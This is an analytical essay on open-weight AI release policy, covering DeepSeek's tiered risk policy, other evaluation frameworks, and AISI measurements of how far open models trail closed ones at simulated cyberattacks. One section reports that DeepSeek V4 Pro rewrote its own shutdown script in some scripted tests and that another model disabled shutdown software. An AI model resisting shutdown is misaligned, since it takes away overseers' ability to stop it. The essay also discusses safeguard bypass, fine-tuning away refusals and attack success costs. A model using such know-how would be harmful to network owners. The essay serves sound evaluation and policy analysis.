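Microsoft and the other signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can only really belong to its user if its weights are open. Otherwise the user has to accept whatever rules a company sets. The essay says ownership could be the difference between "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs", but it also acknowledges that with open weights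 nobody can act as gatekeeper any more, and criminals get the model too.

Tse and colleagues point out that people can adapt an open model to a language that large developers neglect, or run it where there is no reliable internet connection. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for at least some uses, strengthen competition.

How far open release spreads power depends on what else people need to run the models. Few individuals could run Kimi K3 on the hardware Moonshot recommends, so most users will still depend on someone else's data centre, although they can choose the provider. Open release can also create a single point of failure. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open models, they all inherit the same flaws, and downstream developers may not install fixes.

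The benefits for research are easier to establish. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, often needs direct access to the weights. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model without permission, whereas scrutiny of a closed model usually depends on the developer's cooperation. For example, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, although they write that the company redacted nothing important beyond what they noted.

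That investigation also shows a limit of open weights, because it relied on transcripts of what the agents had done. Anyone with the weights can study what a model can do, but seeing what people or agents have actually done with it requires those records. Amodei also doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the reverse is at least as likely.

### Restriction at home and dependence abroad

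The Brookings Institution has published a piece calling policies that impede American open-weight models the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States must build safer open models or cede the field to China.

Saxe is more worried about security than market share. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of the AI computation in liberal democracies runs on models under indirect Chinese control, and that these models are executing commands on everyone's servers. He thinks this danger far outweighs what attackers would gain from stronger American open models, but this is a judgement, since he doesn't estimate the size of the danger or the gain. Cheaper closed American models might also win over many of the customers that open ones would attract, though not those who need a private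 copy.

An American open model that matches a Chinese one gives an attacker little, because an attacker doesn't care where a model comes from. A bank or a ministry may care a lot, so the American release could still be useful to it. This difference resolves the apparent tension between the argument from marginal risk, which holds that one more open model hardly matters because others exist, and the claim that it matters whether an American laboratory published it.

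Governments outside the United States and China have started to worry about depending on either country. In 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The department later reversed the decision, but by then Z.AI had released GLM-5.2, one day after the order, and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run across borders. The day after that release, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin.

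Some governments already rely on open weights to build their own language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Seventeen teams started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and four did both, so 23 of the 40 projects depend at least partly on weights that someone else published.

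China's support for open-weight models could change. In October 2026 Beijing proposed new export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats as a potential shift in that longtime support, with implications for other countries' AI sovereignty. Stanford HAI had already cautioned that the Chinese government's support was not guaranteed to continue. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing isn't cutting off access now but is making clear that it can. She thinks a cutoff could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

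European and American critics had doubted the promise of independence before the October proposal. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that adopting Chinese open models uncritically only replaces one dependency with another. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications: China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them, and ends up controlling the technology that adopters depend on.

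These are good objections to relying on a single supplier, but depending on a downloaded model is different from depending on a subscription. A downloaded model can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous release hard to deal with but also protects legitimate users. The US government could cut foreign institutions off from a hosted model with one order, but the Chinese government can't take Qwen back from Rio. It can only withhold the next version, though that would create a security problem for a city still running this year's model when attackers have a better one.

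## The case for release on conditions

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. A single rule for all ten would probably hold back harmless models or let a dangerous one through. Some developers and researchers would therefore decide model by model. A developer would test each model before release and publish the weights only if the results left enough margin below the developer's red lines.

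That margin has to be wider than it would be for a hosted model, because the developer can't correct a mistake. Suppose there is a chance p that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and that this ability causes harm at a steady rate of h per month for as long as people can use it. Over t months the expected harm is

p × h × t.

If a provider would notice the problem and withdraw a hosted model after two months, while a published copy would stay useful to attackers for two years, t is 12 times as large for the published model. For the expected harm to be the same, p would have to be one-twelfth as large. These figures are invented, real harm wouldn't arrive at a steady rate, and the developer would also have to weigh the benefits of openness against the harm. Still, the example shows why a test result that justifies opening a hosted service may not justify publishing the weights.

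### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, in which it recommits to open weights. It argues that open weights speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders check how a model behaves, keep users' data under local control, and give defenders tools they can adapt, which makes everyone less dependent on any single point of failure. The list matches one in the framework by Tse and colleagues almost word for word. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek sees the main question as which release channel and conditions suit each model, rather than whether to be open at all.

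The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large populations or people who make important decisions. Loss of control means an AI system departs from its intended goals and people can no longer steer it or shut it down.

DeepSeek approves a model's hosted service and the release of its weights separately, so a model can pass for one and fail for the other. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three questions that evaluators ask in each risk area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that type of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is inclined to, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This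 distinction is less reassuring for published weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations.

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas without the filters of its hosted service. But the model can keep its trained refusals during this test, and an attacker would remove those too.

DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with two references. Write c for the new model's result, o for that of the strongest open-weight model, and f for that of the leading frontier models, which people can use only through a controlled service. The levels are:

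- **L1**, if c is below o. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard safety evaluation.
- **L2**, if c is at least o but below f. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which compares the remaining risk with the company's red lines. It must also apply safeguards, preferring those that still work after release, consider releasing the model in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
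- **L3**, if c is at least f. DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which the company documents internally. The committee must approve this release too.

For each hazard, evaluators record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the risk the release itself adds, and the release's contribution to accumulated risk. The last item addresses, at least in principle, the objection that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

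### One model through the levels

Take an invented model with the following scores, where a higher number means a more dangerous capability.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 64 | 60 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 71 | 58 | 70 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 52 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 49 | 63 | L1 |

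The new model scores 55 on average, about the same as the strongest open-weight model and 14 points behind the frontier. Under a policy based on averages, it would get no special treatment. DeepSeek's policy flags its biological score, and catching such scores is the reason to set levels for each area separately.

If the filters on the hosted service stop nearly all harmful biological requests, DeepSeek could approve the service and start earning money from the model while it decides whether to release the weights.

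Given the cyber result, releasing the weights would require a red-line analysis, lasting safeguards and the committee's approval. The biological result is harder to deal with. Suppose DeepSeek's experts put the red line at 80 and estimate that a skilled team could raise the model's score by 6 points, give or take 5, through fine-tuning. In the worst case the model would reach 82, which is over the line, so the weights would stay private. A real analysis would be less exact, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

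凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three options the company would still have: pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability. Alibaba and Tencent have said they will take the third approach, reducing the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models to make open release safer, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). This only works if users can't easily restore the capability, which is why developers are interested in filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

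### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

DeepSeek bases its red lines on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the framework's procedures depend on the developer being able to restrict access to a model, monitor its use, and withdraw it. The companion framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 follows the same stages but replaces the procedures that stop working once the weights are public.

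They judge risk along four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people run the model, which for open weights could be almost anywhere, and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. The enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It is higher if, for example, companies patch software quickly or DNA suppliers screen orders.

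The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. DeepSeek's red-line analysis, as 观察者网 describes it, uses only the first three. That makes it simpler, since a software company is poorly placed to judge how ready the world's hospitals are. But it also leaves out defenders' need for time, which is one of the better reasons to delay a release.

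Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools and jailbreaks published by others. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. A hosted service can try to exclude some of these people, but all four groups can download published weights on the day of release.

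This is why Tse and colleagues want lower triggers for open-weight models, so that developers treat them as dangerous at a lower level of capability. For example, if the red line is at 60 on some scale, a closed model with a raw capability of 80 could stay below it if filters and account checks hold users to the equivalent of 50. An open-weight model with a raw capability of 57 looks safer, but it is over the line if a well-resourced team could fine-tune it to 63.

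The argument is sound, but Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the triggers should be. They prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each dimension, so two honest developers could apply their framework to the same model and reach opposite decisions. Tse and colleagues also think thresholds might rise over time if users prove good at finding and reporting threats.

Their practical advice begins before training. A developer should choose its training data carefully and estimate the "safety gap", the difference in the model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. Research they cite found that this gap widens as models grow, so choosing to build a larger model also means depending more on safeguards that may not last.

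Before release, the developer should fine-tune the model adversarially to see what an attacker could get from it, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the results with what existing tools can do. A model well below the frontier needs only a light evaluation, while one that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as new training data, new tools, or a different release method, so a developer that had tested a model only as a hosted service would have to test it again before publishing the weights.

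After these tests the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary documentation, and must suspend the release of a red one. Yellow models are the hardest to handle. Developers usually control closed models in this zone with identity checks, filters and oversight of deployment, but they can't impose any of these on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release instead, such as access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates the weights.

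Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Its security partners tested the model first, then the company opened the hosted service more widely, and it published the weights last. This order lets a developer act on what it learns before the weights are public. Suppose 5 in 100 candidate models have a dangerous ability, and tests before any release catch 4 of the 5. If the developer published the weights straight after those tests, 1 model in 100 would go out with the ability undetected. If a hosted stage exposed half of the remaining cases, that would fall to 1 in 200.

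Half may be optimistic, though, because people who intend serious harm have good reason to wait for the weights rather than reveal their methods on a service that keeps logs. A hosted stage is more likely to reveal abilities that ordinary users and security partners come across in their work.

### Concordia's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek let outsiders test one of its models before it published the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation but did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Concordia covered the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy, but counted chemical and biological risks separately, for a total of five.

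The main finding about capability is reassuring. Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading closed and open models in cyberattack, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026).

The safeguards did less well. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that they had improved since the previous version, released in April, but were still fragile when testers tried to bypass them. It singles out cybersecurity as an area where people could misuse the model.

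In its tests for loss of control, Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, according to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. But in some tests the model resisted being switched off. It rewrote its own shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the researchers stressed that they saw this in scripted tests and not in real use. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October another Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down, so the behavior doesn't seem to be specific to Concordia's method.

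The difference between 40% and 12% is a good argument for DeepSeek's separate approvals. A company that tested only its hosted service would see the lower figure, while people who download the model get something closer to the higher one. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This result suggests that tests should cover the question, as they do under DeepSeek's policy, but it doesn't refute Tse and colleagues, since rewriting a script in a test falls far short of escaping human control.

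The evaluation also shows that a conditional policy can let through a model with fragile safeguards, such as V4 Pro. It trails the best open-weight model in every area, so it would be L1 in all of them if DeepSeek's own tests agreed with Concordia's. Under the new policy, DeepSeek could then have published it without a red-line analysis.

The evaluation also fell short of the standard that Concordia's own staff helped write. Faisal describes the testing as black-box, meaning that the testers worked from the model's inputs and outputs and didn't alter its weights. Tse and colleagues warn that such tests show only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and they call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. Concordia published its results on 25 November, more than three months after DeepSeek released this version of V4 Pro on 13 August, so they came too late for this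 release, though they can inform the next one.

### A benchmark that rivals can move

In the earlier hypothetical example, DeepSeek held back a model's weights because the model scored 71 in biology. If a less careful developer then publishes the weights of a model that scores 73, the strongest open-weight result rises from 58 to 73, and DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L1 in biology. The model is just as dangerous as before, but DeepSeek no longer has to compare it with a red line in biology.

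DeepSeek could reply with the marginal-risk argument, which is often right for a single release. But then one developer's carelessness relaxes the rules for every company that uses a relative standard. If the rival misjudged its own model, DeepSeek would not have to find the mistake before releasing a second model with the same problem, perhaps one that is cheaper to run.

The policy does allow DeepSeek to stop such a release. The company has said it won't go ahead if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, and its evaluators have to consider accumulated risk. A simple fix would be to require a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed level of capability, regardless of what rivals have published, though that level would be hard to choose.

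Developers release new models often. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, TechNode reported that MiniMax had launched a flagship model called M4 and that Alibaba had released the weights of a new Qwen model. Most releases won't set a record in any risk area, but a single release that does is enough to move a reference.

The frontier reference can also stop advancing. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If the leading closed laboratories slowed down out of caution while DeepSeek kept improving, more of DeepSeek's models would reach L3, which would make its policy stricter. Faster progress at those laboratories would make the policy looser.

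L2 is useful only while the best open-weight models clearly trail the best closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored only about one percentage point below the company's closed frontier model on a biological test. With a gap that small, a slight change in the test could move a model from L1 to L3.

Like DeepSeek, Beam's developer compared its model with what others had already published. The comparison in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the biological capabilities of Beam and 12 open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer rated Beam's effect as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cyber offence and loss of control, and says that outside evaluations, where they applied, supported this. Such a comparison shows what a release adds, but not whether the accumulated risk is acceptable.

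*Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers, but would have developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Trailing a rival's model doesn't count. This avoids the moving-benchmark problem but holds back more models. A model with no dangerous abilities would meet the condition easily, but the developer of a model that has them would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Read strictly, the rule might bar nearly all such models until somebody invents those safeguards. DeepSeek's approach is more realistic in a market where rivals keep publishing, while *Beyond the Binary* has the better standard for a regulator who could bind all of them.

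### Who checks the developer

The ethics committee that approves DeepSeek's L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. It can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases. These arrangements are reasonable, but every voting member works for DeepSeek, which wants to publish its models, and the company records the safety margin that an L3 release depends on in its own files.

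In the model card that accompanies each release, DeepSeek has to name the risks it evaluated, summarise the results and explain its decision to publish. However, ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis of the margin. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how close a model came to helping with a weapon could be dangerous. A developer could still show the analysis to an outside auditor before release, or publish the size of the margin without the details.

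刘 doubts that companies will keep rules they set for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interest. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and had to describe it from copies that readers had saved. This is a small reason for concern. DeepSeek may simply have been correcting the file, but a company can withdraw or rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Such a policy can also mean little in practice. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

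Licences don't help much either. DeepSeek's policy relies partly on licence and usage terms that cover the harms it has identified, but the company releases most of its models under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use them. Even explicit limits are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its model for military purposes.

Concordia is also not a fully independent evaluator. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, wrote a framework with DeepSeek's competitor Z.AI, and was paid by DeepSeek to evaluate V4 Pro. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, some of which were embarrassing for DeepSeek. But an organisation that helped write the red lines is unlikely to notice if they are in the wrong place, so a second evaluator with different methods would be useful.

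Outsiders can test a published model themselves, so a developer that exaggerated its safety margin would risk being caught within weeks, and customers and governments might trust its next release less. But if the model were dangerous, thousands of people would already have downloaded it by the time the developer was caught.

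## How far open models trail closed ones in autonomous cyberattack

Delaying or barring a release achieves less if another developer's open-weight model will soon match the one held back. In cyberattack, the best public measurements of this lag come from AISI, which gives open and closed models the same tasks. It looks for the closed model that an open one performs like and counts the months between their releases. If an open model released at time t₁ performs like a frontier closed model released at time t₀, the lag is

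L = t₁ − t₀.

The result depends on which tasks the testers choose, and on how many closed models they have to compare with.

### The July 2026 study

AISI published its first comparison of this kind in July 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, and GLM-5.2, released in June, because each may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model at release.

The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen of them call for a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for one to three years of experience in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

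GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI took the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could include older models. When it used the full set and raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models.

The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The models had up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI averaged their progress over ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it a little under seven months behind. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in cyber ability.

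AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore applies to the best open-weight model it tested. V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, since V4-Pro didn't get very far for the money. A fairer comparison uses only the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

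| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

On these tasks, V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than a closed model of similar ability. But that figure uses the price of a hosted service, whose operator could keep a log. An attacker who wants a private copy has to pay for the hardware, and may pay more per task than the hosted price if the machines are often idle.

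### Why the two tests give different lags

A narrow task tests one skill, while a long attack also requires a model to keep track of what it has learned, recover from mistakes and use the result of one step in the next. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. Suppose one model succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and neither can retry. The first would complete the whole attack about 72% of the time (0.99³²) and the second about 38% of the time (0.97³²). Real models can retry, so the numbers would be different, but compounding could easily make an open model look closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones.

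A single hard step can also stop a long attack. If a model lacks a skill that step 12 requires, it scores 11, even if it could have completed the remaining 20 steps.

The difference between the two lags may also be partly due to the timing of closed-model releases. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, the previous version, on the network. The two versions were released three months apart, so a slightly better or worse performance could have changed the lag by three months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. For autonomous attacks, I would still give the ranges more weight because only they test autonomy, but I would treat "seven months" as a rough figure.

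### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to full control of the network, and the attack begins after the intruder has gained access.

The missing alarms matter a great deal for a model that succeeds only occasionally. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures cost nothing, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that each attempt also has a 30% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. However often the attacker tries, the chance of ever succeeding is

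0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%.

The 30% is invented, and a company that never checks its alerts might be close to the first case.

These omissions distort the estimate of the lag less than any estimate of the danger, because open and closed models are tested on the same easy network. They would distort the lag estimate more if one kind of model were much better at avoiding detection, which the range doesn't test.

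In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack against Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers are trying such tools, but we can't infer from it how the agents would do against a well-defended network.

### The jump in April 2026

The open models in the July study had caught up with closed models that predated a sudden improvement. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, finished 16. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

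OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this to mean the gains were not limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts, more than the earlier version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

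If open models kept trailing by four to seven months, one of them would match the April models between August and November 2026. AISI warned against relying on this sort of projection, writing that its July result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would replicate the jump. Open developers had kept up while progress was fairly steady, but the jump might have come from something they couldn't copy as quickly, such as a much larger training run.

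### Whether the projection held

Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided the first test in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how it did on The Last Ones, and the earlier evaluations supply the figures for the other models:

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
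| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, open (June 2026) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, open (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US closed models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on average progress, which put it about five months behind. It was less than four months behind Mythos Preview when measured by first completion, slightly ahead of the projection. Average progress is the better guide to general ability, but a single completion also matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one.

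Kimi K3 was much weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

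Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of the test suites. On FrontierCyber, a harder suite, it made progress but had no verified solutions. So by the end of July, an open model had partly reached the April level.

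GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% in Z.AI's tests on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.AI tested. The lag had disappeared on CyberGym, but finding known flaws is only one part of an attack, and GLM-5.2 had been closer to the frontier on individual skills than on a whole operation.

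The strongest evidence came in December from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones.

The first of these, Doing Life, is a small corporate network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine runs real-time antivirus software and that the network disables weaker login methods. Both models used the same tools and had no connection to the internet. AISI turned off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as Moonshot supplied it, and Kimi did not refuse any requests.

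Kimi completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of the network, where Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy.

Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models is better, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results do support AISI's more modest conclusion that the models are comparable. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. If failed attempts cost as much, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success, which is still trivial for a criminal group.

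The projection held, at least for attacks on simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November, the last month of the projected period, and the model matched one from June that was stronger than April's Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Mythos 5 nearly completes The Last Ones on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps.

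However, the November date alone is weak support for the shorter lag. Adding the older figure of six to ten months to April gives October 2026 to February 2027, which also includes November. The match with Mythos 5 is more informative because it implies a lag of about four months from release to release, or five if measured to the release of the weights. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". One successful projection doesn't show that the lag will stay the same, and the July warning also applies to the next jump.

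### Other measures of the gap

GLM-5.2 seems to have trailed closed models by less in cyber than in general ability. The US government's CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| What the testers compared | Open model | Similar closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
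| Narrow cyber tasks, UK | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, UK | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| The Last Ones, UK | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, US | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capabilities, US | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| New cyber ranges, UK | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4 months, or 5 to the weights |

A general capability index is a poor substitute for a cyber test, because a developer can train a model specifically for coding and security, which may improve its cyber ability more than its other abilities.

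A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the closed models are. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest closed models, even though it was only a few months behind. Both can be true when the frontier is moving fast. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites AISI's finding in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. If the doubling time is d and the lag is L, closed models can handle tasks

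2^(L/d)

times as long as open ones can. Suppose the lag falls from eight months to five while the doubling time falls from eight months to four. The ratio rises from 2 to about 2.4, so the open models are closer in time but further behind in ability. These numbers are only an example, but they show why a shorter lag isn't necessarily good news for open developers.

Open models can become more dangerous to defenders even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. Between July and December the lag stayed roughly the same, but the best open model went from stalling at step 11 of an attack on a poorly defended network to sometimes taking over a better-protected one.

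### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Open developers may not need a new base model for each improvement. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.AI improved its coding results through further training, without replacing the underlying model. Such training usually takes less time than building a model from scratch, so a developer with a good base model could respond quickly to a new closed model.

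Extra computation during an attack could help too. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. If open models benefit in the same way, their lower prices would let an attacker make up some of the gap with closed models by running them for longer. Longer runs won't help a model that reaches a step it can't do at all.

The real lag may be slightly shorter than the published one. AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, and an attacker could also fine-tune one for hacking. But AISI tests the open models it expects to do best, so the typical open model is further behind.

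Distillation could shorten the lag by letting a developer copy some abilities without rediscovering how to produce them, but the copy may be uneven. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. A plausible mechanism is that closed services block many requests for working exploits, so their outputs contain few examples to learn from. If so, the filters that hinder misuse of closed models would also slow developers who try to copy them. Nobody has established that this happened with Kimi K3. American limits on chips and distillation could also lengthen the lag, if they work.

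Release decisions can change the lag even when developers' know-how stays the same. Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 with security partners for two weeks, which added two weeks to the lag for that model. Alibaba and Tencent would lengthen the lag in cyber if they removed hacking abilities from the models they publish. If a closed developer keeps a strong model to itself for three months, the measured lag shrinks by up to three months, because it is counted from the closed model's release. Defenders outside the laboratory also can't use the model during those months.

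### The preparation window

The lag sets an upper limit on the preparation window. Outside defenders can't start work until they have access to the closed model or to what somebody else has found with it. If that takes a months, the window is

W = L − a.

If open models trail closed ones by five months and defenders need one month to arrange access to a closed model, they have four months left before open models catch up. If finding and fixing a flaw takes two months, their customers have two months to install the fix. An organisation that normally updates its systems every quarter would miss that deadline.

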